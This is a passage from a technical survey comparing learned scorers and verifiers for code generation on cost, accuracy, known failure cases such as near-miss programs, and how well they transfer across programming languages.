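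The scorer adds a modest amount after ten tests. It raised best-of-64 by 0.9 percentage points on CodeContests and 0.5 on MBPP, but lowered it by 2.4 on HumanEval, and it cut speed by roughly half to nearly nine tenths. It helped more when a stronger policy, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote the contest solutions. There it raised best-of-64 from 25.8% to 28.1%, possibly because more of the surviving programs were correct and there was more to gain from ranking them well.

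Running the full suite on 100,000 contest programs cost about $28 at cloud prices from January 2026. Staged verification with a scorer cost $1.30 to $2.40, depending mostly on the GPU price, and the tests-only filters cost $0.63 to $0.69. At the lowest of the three GPU prices, the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer alone would cost about $3.70, more than staged verification, because it has to score every program.

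These savings come from test suites that take a long time to run. Contest programs take long to test partly because some are slow and the full suite lets them run for up to 30 seconds, whereas the filter stops them after 3. Orlanski and colleagues also included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the policy answers with short programs, each of which can be verified by a single check of the number it prints. The full check handled 88 programs per second and reached 98.0%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer handled 114 per second and reached 87.1%. When the full check is this quick, using the scorer gains little speed and loses 11 percentage points.

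A team could also get most of the savings without a scorer by running ten tests on every program and the full suite only on the survivors. This would not reduce accuracy, because a program that fails any test is wrong. Orlanski and colleagues call this a promising direction but did not try it. If 3% to 10% of the programs survive and take an average time to test, a rough estimate from their figures is 24 to 54 programs per second, at a cost of about $1.60 to $3.60 per 100,000 programs. Correct programs may take longer than average because they have to complete every test. Even so, the price is close to that of staged verification with a scorer, and best-of-64 would stay at 20.7% instead of falling to 18.1%.

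All these measurements come from single-file Python programs. In a real repository, running even one test may require starting a container, installing dependencies and building the project. Orlanski and colleagues expect scorers to be most useful there, because this setup adds a large fixed overhead to even a quick filter, but they did not measure this.

### When someone has to write the tests first

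The comparison above assumes that tests already exist. If they don't, the time needed to write them should be counted too. Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with CURE, a method in which a language model writes eight tests per problem and the system selects the program that passes the most. On 467 Codeforces problems with eight candidate programs each, CURE took 3.20 seconds per problem and CodeScaler took 0.31, and the two methods were about equally good at selecting programs.

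About two thirds of CURE's time went into writing the tests. Running them took 517 seconds, while CodeScaler took 146 seconds to score the programs. If the tests already existed, CodeScaler's speed advantage would shrink from tenfold to about 3.5-fold. Both ratios exclude the time to write the candidate programs, which is the same for both methods, so including it would make the advantage smaller.

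CodeScaler, which has 8 billion parameters, scored about 26 programs per second on an A100 GPU, close to the speed of the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer in the previous comparison. The GPUs and programs differed, so the two figures are weak evidence of how the models compare, but they show that an 8-billion-parameter model can still score short programs quickly. When Zhu and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter version of CodeScaler to choose among eight programs, the share of problems solved was about six percentage points lower than with the 8-billion-parameter version.

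Scoring whole trajectories takes more memory and computation than scoring short inputs. Shum and colleagues report that accepting 256,000 tokens takes about twice the GPU memory of accepting 32,000, and that two A100 GPUs are enough to run SWE-RM. They add that latency barely depends on input length, because the model processes the input in parallel and generates only one token. Computation still grows with input length, so a service that scores many long trajectories will need more GPUs than one that scores as many short ones.

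For coding agents, though, scoring attempts often costs less than generating them. An agent that chooses among 32 attempts must first generate all 32, and even a free scorer would not reduce that cost.

### Checking only some of an agent's steps

One way to avoid generating so many complete attempts is to judge single actions before the agent carries them out. Doing this at every step also takes a lot of compute, because the agent has to propose several actions each time. In *SWE-Verifier*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter generative verifier to decide when to consider alternatives. The agent proposes one action and carries it out if the verifier scores it highly enough. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, and the same verifier picks the best.

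Zou and colleagues used a stronger model instead of a test suite to label their training data. They took 500 successful trajectories by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had weaker and stronger models suggest five actions for each step. They removed near-duplicates, ran the remaining actions and recorded the results. GPT-5.6 then scored the actions using these results. The final training set had 30,000 labelled actions from 6,000 steps. Running the actions still required working environments.

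The verifier was tested on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent's model. Costs are relative to those of the same agent without any checking.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Three full attempts, MiniMax-M2.7 as judge | 75.9% | 3.50 | – |
| Every step, MiniMax-M2.7 as judge | 75.3% | 3.35 | 100% |
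| Every step, untrained small model as judge | 76.4% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Selected steps, untrained small model | 76.9% | 1.20 | 12.6% |
| Selected steps, SWE-Verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 | 3.4% |

Results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash were similar, although the training data contained none of its actions. SWE-Verifier raised the share of solved tasks from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. Three full attempts with a judge also reached 74.3%, at 4.19 times the cost.

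The accuracy gains are small. MiniMax-M2.7 gained 1.7 percentage points, or eight or nine tasks out of 500, while the standard deviation between runs without checking was 1.4 points. Most of the gain also appeared with the untrained model. Training mainly made the verifier more sparing, which reduced the additional cost from 20% to 9%.

More checking could reduce the share of tasks solved. On a subset of 202 tasks, the agent solved 72.3% when a version of the verifier that gave only scores, without written criteria, checked 0.5% of the steps. It solved 67.2% when that verifier checked every step, compared with 68.5% without checking. Zou and colleagues suggest that the training groups contained clearly different actions, while an agent's own alternatives are often nearly identical and harder to rank.

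Their cost formula explains why checking every step is so expensive:

```
cost = (1 - z) · ( x · [1 + α·c·(n - 1)]
                 + y · [1 + c·(n - 1)]
                 + c · (x + β·y) )
```

Here *x* and *y* are the shares of the original cost spent on reading and writing, *c* is the share of steps checked, and *n* is the number of actions proposed at each checked step. Providers charge less for text that the model has just read, and α is that reduced price as a fraction of the normal one. β is the ratio of the judge's writing cost to the agent's, and *z* is the fraction by which better decisions shorten the trajectory. The last line is the judge's cost, assuming the same prices as for the agent.

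If *x* = 0.8, *y* = 0.2, α = 0.2, β = 2 and *n* = 3, and the trajectory stays the same length, checking every step costs 1.12 + 0.60 + 1.20 = 2.92 times the original. The trajectory would have to be 66% shorter to break even. With a free judge, the last term disappears, but the trajectory would still have to be 42% shorter. The largest reduction that Zou and colleagues observed was 19%. If the agent checks only 5% of its steps and the judge is free, the cost is 1.036 times the original, and a 3% reduction is enough.

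The reported costs exclude the small verifier because it runs on the user's own hardware. But it occupies a GPU when it reads the history at each of the roughly 46 steps per task, so the true overhead is above 9%. How far above depends on how busy that GPU is.

### When training pays for itself

Whether a scorer saves money overall depends on how many candidates it will judge. Suppose that it selects as well as the tests do. Let *t* be the cost of testing one candidate and *s* the cost of scoring one. Each scored candidate then saves *t* − *s*, and the number needed to recover the cost of training is

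```
N = (P + G + L·t + T) / (t - s)
```

where *P* is the cost of preparing tasks, *G* the cost of generating training candidates, *L* the number of those candidates that someone had to test for labels, and *T* the cost of GPU time for training. Since *t* − *s* is smaller than *t*, *N* is always larger than *L*. A scorer that needed new test runs for all its labels must therefore judge more candidates than went into its labels before it can pay for itself, however cheap scoring becomes.

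On the contest programs in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, staged verification at $1.30 saves about $27 per 100,000 programs compared with the full suite. Recovering each $1,000 of training cost therefore takes 3.7 million programs, or about 29,000 problems with 128 candidates each. This estimate favors the scorer because it ignores that staged verification was less accurate than the full suite. Running ten tests without a scorer cost only $0.69. Compared with that, the scorer adds about one percentage point of accuracy but saves no money, so no volume of use recovers its training cost.

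Scorers are more likely to save money on repositories, where each test run is more expensive. The table assumes that testing a patch costs five cents, including starting the environment, and that scoring it costs one cent. It covers a scorer trained like SWE-RM, with the $6,800 of GPU time estimated above, 100,000 labelled trajectories, and 400,000 generated ones at ten cents each. Each row includes the costs of the rows above it.

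| Costs to recover | Total | Patches needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time only, with labelled trajectories already available | $6,800 | 170,000 |
| Testing 100,000 trajectories | $11,800 | 295,000 |
| Generating 400,000 trajectories | $51,800 | 1.3 million |
| Preparing tasks in a new language | $62,300 | 1.6 million |

At 32 attempts per task, 1.3 million patches is about 40,000 tasks. A large company or a lab training its own agents might reach that number, but a small team probably would not. The price of a trajectory matters most. If each one costs $1 instead of ten cents, the figure in the third row rises to about 10 million patches. The first row still applies to a team that can reuse tested trajectories from an earlier training run, as Zhu and colleagues did with contest programs.

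If the patches have no tests, *t* also includes the cost of writing them. If *t* is 50 cents per patch, each score saves 49 cents. The training costs stay the same because SWE-RM's tasks already came with tests, so the third row falls to about 106,000 patches.

The last row estimates the cost of building a collection of runnable tasks for another language, which may be needed because public collections are mostly in Python. The estimate is based on Pan and colleagues' Python collection, which took 200 hours of human work, at an assumed $50 an hour, and 10,000 hours of processor time, at an assumed five cents an hour.

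How soon a scorer pays for itself therefore depends partly on whether it transfers between languages. Suppose a company works in ten languages. If one scorer trained on Python works for all of them, it pays for itself after 1.3 million patches in total. If each language needs its own data, the total rises to about 15 million, and the savings in each language must cover the cost of that language's data. A company that judges 20,000 Rust patches a year would need almost 80 years to recover the cost of the Rust data. If the Python-trained scorer already works on Rust, using it on those patches saves $800 a year from the start.

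## Wrong programs that learned scorers rate highly

A scorer that uses little compute is no help if it ranks a wrong program first. Learned scorers make this mistake even on short Python programs like those in their training data, and they make it far more often with some kinds of wrong program than with others.

### Where failing programs land in the ranking

Orlanski and colleagues had their scorers rank 128 programs per problem, with rank 1 as the best. Programs with syntax errors had a mean rank of 96.7, well towards the bottom, while programs that failed tests had a mean rank of 65.3, almost exactly in the middle. The researchers conclude that the programs that failed tests were ranked about 31 places too high.

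That comparison exaggerates the fault, because the two groups differ greatly in size. About 90% of the programs for the contest problems fail, so their mean rank is always close to the middle of the list. If 115 of 128 programs fail, even a perfect scorer would rank them 14 to 128, with a mean of 71.

The paper's averages across several benchmarks are easier to interpret. Ten tests removed about 64 of the 128 programs per problem. These failing programs would have a mean rank of about 97 under a perfect scorer and 64.5 in a random order. The 1.5-billion-parameter scorer gave them a mean rank of 83.5. About five programs per problem had syntax errors, and their mean rank was 113, against a possible 126. The scorer therefore moved programs that failed tests about 60% of the way from a random ranking to a perfect one, and programs with syntax errors about 80% of the way.

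### One character in the wrong place

Suppose the task is to compute how many pages a website needs to show a number of items, with a fixed number per page:

```python
def pages(items, size):         # correct
    return (items + size - 1) // size

def pages(items, size):         # one character missing
    return (items + size - 1) / size
```

With 10 items and 4 per page, the first program returns 3 and the second returns 3.25.

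The two programs differ by only one token, and `/` is the right operator in many other programs. To penalise it here, the scorer must infer that the answer has to be a whole number and that this division often leaves a remainder. Training probably does little to teach this, because the wrong program in a typical pair differs from the correct one in many places, and the scorer can use any of those differences to lower its loss. The wrong program can then score almost as high as the correct version, and higher than a clumsier program that works.

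Orlanski and colleagues found that their scorer ranked some programs highly even though they failed the first test. It gave rank 2 to a program that used `/` instead of `//` in a binary search, and rank 3 to one that computed `int(x / y)` instead of `x // y`. The last two expressions agree for small positive numbers, but when `x` is −3 and `y` is 2, the first gives −1 and the second gives −2.

Another pattern was removing items from a collection while looping over it:

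```python
def drop_negatives(nums):
    for x in nums:
        if x < 0:
            nums.remove(x)
    return nums
```

This correctly returns `[3]` for `[-1, 3, -2]`, but it returns `[-2, 3]` for `[-1, -2, 3]`. After the loop removes −1, the −2 moves into the first position, and the loop goes on to the second without checking it. Adding three characters to loop over a copy, `nums[:]`, fixes the error.

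If the scorer penalised such patterns, they would be rarer among its top-ranked programs than among all candidates. On the contest problems, two were more common. The use of `/` in place of `//` rose from 2.9% of all candidates to 3.4% of the scorer's top 16, and removal inside a loop rose from 1.3% to 2.1%. On easier exercises, the scorer did rank programs with some slips lower, and the share with float division in a binary search fell from 1.5% to 0.7%.

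These patterns explain only a small part of the problem. The five that the paper lists for contest problems occur in at most 10% of the top-16 programs, while most of the top programs are wrong. Two of the five are not errors in themselves, because `while len(x) > 0` does the same thing as `while x` for a list, and Python's integers do not overflow. These two may just be common in programs that fail for other reasons.

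Some judges mark code as correct even when it has syntax errors. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) used Qwen-2.5-72B, a general-purpose model from 2024, to mark answers as correct or incorrect without running them. Many of the answers came from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that, for unknown reasons, had begun to write invalid Python in 67% of its attempts. Nearly all the invalid answers had an unmatched closing bracket, such as the last one in `range(1, len(numbers)))`. The judge marked 60.6% of the invalid answers as correct, compared with 83.4% of the valid ones. Unlike the scorers in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, it was not trained specifically to tell correct programs from wrong ones.

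### Near-misses, stronger authors and altered code

The Aletheia experiments separate three changes that might mislead a scorer. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained their reasoning verifiers only on easy lists of candidate programs. Models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters wrote these candidates, and the wrong candidates passed at most half of the tests. The researchers then tested the verifiers on new problems of the same kind and on three harder sets.

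In the first harder set, models of 27 to 70 billion parameters wrote the candidates, but the wrong candidates still passed at most half of the tests. In the second, the wrong candidates passed 70% to 90% of them. In the third, the researchers altered the text around the code to make wrong programs look better or correct ones look worse, without changing what any program does. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, and guessing would again give 32%.

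| Test set | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 49.6 | 74.8 | 88.0 |
| Stronger models as authors | 46.1 | 67.3 | 83.7 |
| Altered code | 41.0 | 65.0 | 83.7 |
| Near-miss programs | 40.7 | 53.1 | 66.8 |

The 14-billion-parameter verifier lost only 4.3 points when stronger models, some five times its size, wrote the candidate programs. This suggests that a small scorer may be able to judge a large policy, at least when the wrong programs are clearly wrong.

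The 7- and 14-billion-parameter verifiers both lost about 21 points on near-misses. The programs in the near-miss lists are also shorter and more alike than those in the other sets, so there are fewer differences for the verifier to detect.

The verifier's robustness to altered code depended heavily on how much it could reason. At 14 billion parameters, doubling the reasoning limit in training from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens raised accuracy on altered code from 65.7% to 83.7%, but accuracy on near-misses rose only from 61.7% to 66.8%. A verifier that traces what the code does has less need to rely on claims about it. The smallest verifiers did not benefit until they could reason at length. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% on altered code, slightly worse than guessing.

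Paul and colleagues ran scalar scorers on pairs of programs from the same altered-code suite. The next table shows these results beside two others from their work. The first column covers all their correctness pairs, and the last covers a small subset in which the wrong program passes most of its tests. Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and about 18 of 37 in the last. The ranges span C++, Java and Python.

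| Scorer | All correctness pairs | Altered code | Nearly correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM, 0.6 billion parameters | 77.0% | 50–53% | 17 of 37 |
| Themis-RM, 8 billion | 91.8% | 72–75% | 23 of 37 |
| Themis-RM, 32 billion | 94.3% | 81–83% | 33 of 37 |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 87.4% | 72–75% | 16 of 37 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 87.3% | 57–58% | 14 of 37 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron, 70 billion | 88.8% | 56–63% | 21 of 37 |

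Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicts robustness poorly. Skywork-Reward-V2 and CodeScaler have nearly equal ordinary accuracy (first column) but differ by about 16 points on altered code. The smallest Themis-RM is right on 77% of ordinary pairs but does little better than chance when the text around the code is misleading.

The reasoning verifiers seem to handle such text better. Aletheia's 14-billion-parameter model chose correctly 83.7% of the time among up to five candidates, which is harder than choosing between two. The largest Themis-RM has more than twice as many parameters and chose correctly on 81% to 83% of pairs. But Aletheia's verifiers were trained only on contest problems like those in the suite, whereas Themis-RM has to judge many other kinds of code.

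### Degrees of partial correctness

Paul and colleagues conclude from the last column of the table that most scorers cannot tell degrees of partial correctness apart. Only the larger Themis-RM models and a few others did well. Some did far worse than guessing. UltraRM, a general-purpose scorer with 13 billion parameters, was right on only 6 of the 37 pairs, so something about the nearly correct programs must have affected its scores more than correctness did.

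There are only 37 pairs, all in Python, and each is worth 2.7 percentage points. A score of 16 or 21 out of 37 is compatible with guessing, and the gap between 16 and 23 could be chance. The largest Themis-RM scored 33, which is clearly better than guessing.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues provide firmer evidence, because they also had their verifiers rank all the programs in a list by the share of tests passed. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Their best 14-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.60 on ordinary lists, or about 80% of pairs in the right order. On lists of near-misses it reached 0.31, or about 65%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 0.09, or about 55%.

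This weakens one argument for graded scores, that they can reward partial progress where a pass/fail test gives 0. Failing programs do get different scores, but the ranking is least reliable among those closest to being correct.

### Why more candidates make rare errors common

Best-of-N selection returns only the program with the highest score, so a single overrated program is enough to spoil the result. Suppose that 20% of a policy's programs are correct and 1% are wrong but score higher than any correct one. The remaining 79% are wrong and score low. The chance that at least one overrated program appears among N candidates is

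```
1 - 0.99^N
```

Selection succeeds if no overrated program appears and at least one correct program does. The probability of that is

```
0.99^N - 0.79^N
```

Here 0.99^N is the chance that none of the N candidates is overrated, and 0.79^N is the chance that all N are ordinary wrong programs. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with 0.1% of programs overrated instead of 1%.

| Candidates | An overrated program appears (1%) | Selection succeeds (1%) | Selection succeeds (0.1%) |
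|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 82.8% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 72.4% | 96.8% |
| 128 | 72.4% | 27.6% | 88.0% |

Extra candidates help at first because they make it more likely that at least one program is correct. Once that is nearly certain, adding more mostly increases the chance that the scorer will overrate a wrong one. With an error rate of 1%, selection works best at 14 candidates, and at 128 it is barely better than picking a single program at random.

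Real scorers decline more slowly than this calculation predicts, because it treats every candidate as an independent draw with the same error rate for every problem. A policy tends to repeat its mistakes, so overrated programs cluster on certain problems and leave others unaffected. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, for instance, got worse only beyond about 400 candidates.

A scorer with high pairwise accuracy can still often select wrong programs on hard problems, where few candidates are correct. If only one of 64 candidates is correct, it has to outscore 63 wrong ones to be selected. If those comparisons were independent, a scorer that is right on 94% of pairs would select it about 2% of the time, and one that is right on 99% would select it about 53% of the time. The true figures are higher because every comparison involves the same correct program, which will win most of them if its score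 is high.

Fetanat's results show the same effect in a judge that only approves or rejects. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge approved at least one of the damaged model's answers on 96.4% of the problems. After a syntax check removed the invalid answers, the figure fell to 66.5%, so on about 30% of the problems every answer the judge approved was code that could not run.

Only 28.3% of the problems had an answer that passed the tests. This figure is too low because some task descriptions left out the function name that the tests call, so correct programs could fail.

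The judge also missed most of the damage when the models had more attempts at each problem. With one attempt, it scored the damaged model 16 points below the original. With 128 attempts, the gap in the judge's scores shrank to 0.7 points, although the gap measured by the tests was still about 16 points.

### How far larger models and harder training pairs help

These errors may be limited to small models with easy training data, and the evidence on size largely supports this. Accuracy rose with size on all four Aletheia test sets, and Themis-RM went from near chance to more than 80% on altered code. The scorers in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, where the single-character errors appeared, had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

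Larger size has not, however, closed the gap in accuracy between near-miss lists and ordinary ones. Aletheia's 14-billion-parameter verifier was 13.7 points more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one on near-misses, and about as much more accurate on ordinary lists. A better starting model helped as much as doubling the size. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues repeated the training with the newer 7-billion-parameter Olmo3, it was right on 67.7% of the near-miss lists, slightly more than the older 14-billion-parameter model, and on 86.2% of the ordinary ones. None of these comparisons includes a frontier model from late 2026, which would probably let fewer near-misses through.

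The evidence for training on harder pairs is weaker. Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler from Skywork-Reward-V2, using pairs that counted near-misses as wrong. This training brought a large gain on altered code. On the nearly correct programs, though, CodeScaler was right on 16 of 37 pairs and Skywork-Reward-V2 on 14, a difference too small to show that the training helped.

Paul and colleagues' training data included about 55,000 pairs in which a language model had inserted bugs into a program while keeping its structure, and almost 3,000 pairs chosen to focus on wrong programs that pass most of their tests. These pairs may explain why the largest Themis-RM does so well on near-misses, but the team did not test this by training a version without them. The 0.6-billion-parameter version had the same kind of training and still performed at chance, so hard pairs are not enough for a very small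 model.

A direct test on another small model gave a similar result. Venkatkrishna and colleagues retrained their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on a mixture that included near-misses, programs by stronger models and altered code. With the full training recipe, it was right on 39.1% of the near-miss lists, compared with 40.7% after training on easy lists alone. They did not repeat the test with the larger verifiers, which might have had more capacity to learn from the harder examples.

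Even if overrated programs were much rarer, adding more candidates would eventually lower the success rate. In the calculation above, making them ten times rarer raises the best achievable success rate from 83% to 97%, but raises the best number of candidates only from 14 to 24.

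## Transfer from one programming language to another

The errors described so far mostly involve Python, where scorers have the most training data. Other languages add a difficulty, because the same text can be right in one language and wrong in another. Binary search, for example, finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the range that is left. If that range runs from position `lo` to position `hi`, many programs compute the middle as `(lo + hi) / 2`. The result depends on the language:

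| Language | `lo` = 3, `hi` = 6 | `lo` = 1.5 billion, `hi` = 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Python 3 | 4.5 | 1,750,000,000.0 |
| JavaScript | 4.5 | 1,750,000,000 |
| Ruby | 4 | 1,750,000,000 |
| Java, with the usual `int` type | 4 | −397,483,648 |

A binary search that finds the midpoint by adding two positions and dividing by 2 with `/` crashes at its first step in Python 3, because dividing integers with `/` always gives a float, which a list does not accept as an index. In Java, dividing one integer by another drops the fraction, so the search works on any array of ordinary size. It can fail on very large arrays because a Java `int` cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. A sum of 3.5 billion wraps around by 4,294,967,296 to −794,967,296, and half of that is not a valid index.

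The repairs differ too. In Python, the repair is to replace `/` with `//`. In Java, `//` starts a comment, which removes the semicolon from `int mid = (lo + hi) // 2;`, so the line does not compile. The usual Java repair is `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, which avoids computing the large sum `lo + hi`.

A scorer trained only on Python might learn that `/` in a binary search is a bug, and then give low scores to working Java programs. It would also probably learn little about overflow, because Python's integers have no upper limit. Many other errors are the same across languages, such as stopping a loop one step too early or failing to handle an empty list. Some transfer between languages is therefore likely, but measuring how much requires experiments.

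### A benchmark in eight languages

The broadest test so far is Themis-CodeRewardBench, which Paul and colleagues released in May 2026 along with their Themis-RM scorers. It has 8,866 pairs of programs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. One program in each pair is better on one of the five criteria that Themis-RM scores, and a scorer is right if it rates that program higher.

About half of the correctness pairs come from one existing collection of contest programs and their repaired versions. Existing collections had almost no pairs for many combinations of language and criterion, so Paul and colleagues added pairs from GitHub commits. They looked for commits that changed a single file and trained small classifiers to pick out those relevant to each criterion. They kept only changes that had been merged and not reverted, from projects with at least 15 stars, five contributors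 and ten reported issues. Several language models then had to agree that the change had one clear purpose. Since commits don't come with a task description, a language model wrote one that could plausibly lead a programmer to either version.

Themis-RM's training pairs include commits found in the same way as the benchmark's, but from other projects and from before March 2019. The benchmark's commits date from June 2019 to January 2021. The separation by project and date keeps the same change from appearing in both sets, although the scorers still benefit from having trained on pairs of the same kind.

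Coverage remains uneven. Python has 2,566 pairs and C# only 188, all of them from commits. For an accuracy of *p* measured on *n* pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

```
1.96 · sqrt( p · (1 - p) / n )
```

At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error would be 1.5 percentage points for Python and 5.7 for C#. Only 42 of the C# pairs concern correctness, and the margin for those alone would be 12 points.

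### Accuracy by language

The table gives results for two scorers with 8 billion parameters, CodeScaler and Themis-RM. The accuracies cover all five criteria together.

| Language | Pairs | Share on correctness | Themis-RM | CodeScaler | CodeScaler, predicted from the mix of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 439 | 69% | 90.2% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| C# | 188 | 22% | 90.4% | 78.2% | 75.1% |
| C++ | 1,471 | 61% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
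| Go | 726 | 76% | 91.6% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| Java | 1,467 | 62% | 92.4% | 84.0% | 81.6% |
| JavaScript | 1,084 | 51% | 89.9% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| Python | 2,566 | 40% | 88.8% | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Ruby | 925 | 55% | 88.8% | 77.1% | 80.5% |

CodeScaler scores lowest on Python, the language with the most training material, mostly because of the mix of criteria in the Python pairs. Only 40% of them concern correctness, where CodeScaler is right 87.4% of the time, and 26% concern speed, where it is right 61.3% of the time. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the accuracy CodeScaler would have in each language if its accuracy on each criterion were the same in all eight. The actual accuracy is always within 3.5 points of this figure, so most of the variation between languages comes from the mix of criteria.

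Paul and colleagues conclude that most existing scorers vary only modestly between common and less common languages. The table supports this for CodeScaler, and Themis-RM varies less, by about four points. Some other scorers vary more, including Llama-3.3-Nemotron, a general-purpose scorer with 70 billion parameters, which ranged from 70.2% on C# to 85.0% on Go. However, C# has the smallest share of correctness pairs and the largest margin of error.

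A separate experiment by Paul and colleagues avoids the problem of mixed criteria, at least for three languages. For each contest problem, the scorers ranked 40 programs in each of C++, Java and Python, and the researchers measured how well the scores correlated with the test results (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). The 8-billion-parameter Themis-RM reached 0.44 in all three languages, and CodeScaler was between 0.44 and 0.45. AceCodeRM, another scorer made for code, did not transfer as well. Its 32-billion-parameter version reached 0.34 in Python but only 0.03 in C++ and 0.07 in Java.

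### Training on one language or several

These comparisons do not show why one scorer transfers and another does not, because the scorers differ in much more than their training languages. Paul and colleagues therefore trained their 8-billion-parameter model four times, on 50,000 pairs each time. One run used only Python, one only Java, one a selection of widely used languages, and one all eight. The table shows the accuracy of each scorer, again over all five criteria.

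| Tested on | Trained on Python | Trained on Java | Trained on widely used languages | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 86% | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| JavaScript | 83% | 82% | 86% | 84% |
| Ruby | 84% | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| Java | 74% | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| C | 72% | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| C# | 70% | 79% | 81% | 83% |
| C++ | 70% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Go | 73% | 75% | 84% | 88% |
| All pairs | 78.6% | 81.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |

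Comparisons along a row are the most reliable because they use the same pairs. In C, C#, C++, Go and Java, the scorer trained on Python was 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate than the one trained on all eight languages. In C++, it ranked 30% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 16% for the scorer trained on all eight. In JavaScript and Ruby, it was behind by less than two points.

Python, JavaScript and Ruby are dynamically typed, so a value's type, such as number or text, is determined only while the program runs. The other five languages are statically typed, so the compiler determines each variable's type beforehand. Paul and colleagues observe that scorers trained on Python transfer better to dynamically typed languages, while scorers trained on Java transfer better to statically typed ones.

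Similar typing seems to help, but it explains the Java results less fully than the Python results. On C, C# and C++, the scorer trained on Java beat the one trained on Python by 8 to 10 points, but on Go, which is also statically typed, it was only three points better. The scorer trained on Java was also more accurate on JavaScript and Python than on any of those four statically typed languages. The midpoint example doesn't follow the split between static and dynamic typing either, since Ruby is dynamically typed but divides integers much as Java does.

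The gap between a scorer's best and worst languages is 5 points for the scorer trained on all eight languages, 16.5 for the one trained on Python and 12.6 for the one trained on Java. Paul and colleagues describe the differences between languages as small for all four scorers, which is fair for the scorer trained on all eight but not for the Python and Java scorers. The Python scorer's C# figure is uncertain, but its C++ figure is just as low and is based on 1,471 pairs, so chance cannot explain its gap.

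The scorer trained on Python did better than Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose scorer of the same size, on Python, JavaScript and Ruby, but worse on the other five languages. It was right on 73.5% of the Java pairs and 69.8% of the C++ pairs, compared with 84.5% and 77.5% for Skywork-Reward-V2. This is not a controlled comparison, because the scorers' training data differ in more than language. Still, a team working in Java would have done better with the general-purpose scorer.

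The results do not separate correctness from the other criteria, but at least part of the loss must be in judging correctness. In Go, 76% of the pairs concern correctness. If the whole 15-point loss on Go came from the other 24%, accuracy on those pairs would have to fall by 64 points, to 36% at best, which is far below guessing. The loss might still lie mainly in judgements of speed or style. Almost a third of the C++ pairs concern speed, and what makes a C++ program fast is often different from what makes a Python program fast.

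### Rare languages

In Paul and colleagues' tests, an unseen language is one that was missing from the scorer's training pairs. But all eight languages in the benchmark are widely used, so the pretraining data for the underlying Qwen3 model almost certainly included a great deal of code in each. Paul and colleagues suggest that this pretraining is one reason their scorers perform so evenly across languages. If so, transfer should be weaker for languages with little public code.

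They did not test this, and there appear to be no published figures for how often a learned scorer prefers the correct program in Rust, Swift or Haskell. Paul and colleagues consider Rust and Swift among the hardest languages to use tests for, so figures are missing for some of the cases where a scorer would be most useful. They also released about 3 million merged single-file commits in 24 languages, which could be used to build such a test.

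The closest evidence comes from models that predict what a program will do. *SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2025) tested whether language models could predict the printed output of complete programs. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 96% of the Python programs, 78% of the Julia programs and 65% of the Rust programs. Lyu and colleagues attribute the drop to Rust's strict ownership rules, which govern which part of a program may use a piece of memory. That explanation is doubtful, because those rules mainly determine whether a program compiles, and all the test programs compiled.

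The drop itself is also uncertain. The multi-language part of *SURGE* has 150 problems and, judging by the percentages, about 20 are in Rust, so each Rust problem changes the score by about five percentage points. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, was right on 85% of the Rust programs and only 69% of the Java ones. The problems come from McEval, which uses different tasks for each language, as Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-LCB*. Some of the gap may therefore arise because the programs are harder in some languages.

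*CRUXEVAL-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reduced both difficulties by translating the same problems into 19 languages, with at least 600 in each. Models had to work out a program's output from its input, or the reverse. A model trained only on Python was right at most 34.4% of the time in any other language. Guessing an exact output almost never works, so the model had clearly learned something that carries over between languages, but not enough to be a reliable judge. Results were correlated for some pairs of languages, such as JavaScript and TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript. Results in Racket, a much less common language, were less correlated with those in the other languages.

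Newer models still do worse in some languages than in others, even among the most common ones. In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models read real source files and list which functions would call which others when the program ran. They checked the answers by running the code and scored them with F1, which combines the share of listed calls that happened with the share of actual calls that the model listed.

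| Model | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1 | 74.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 53.3 | 33.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 57.1 | 32.5 | 50.3 |

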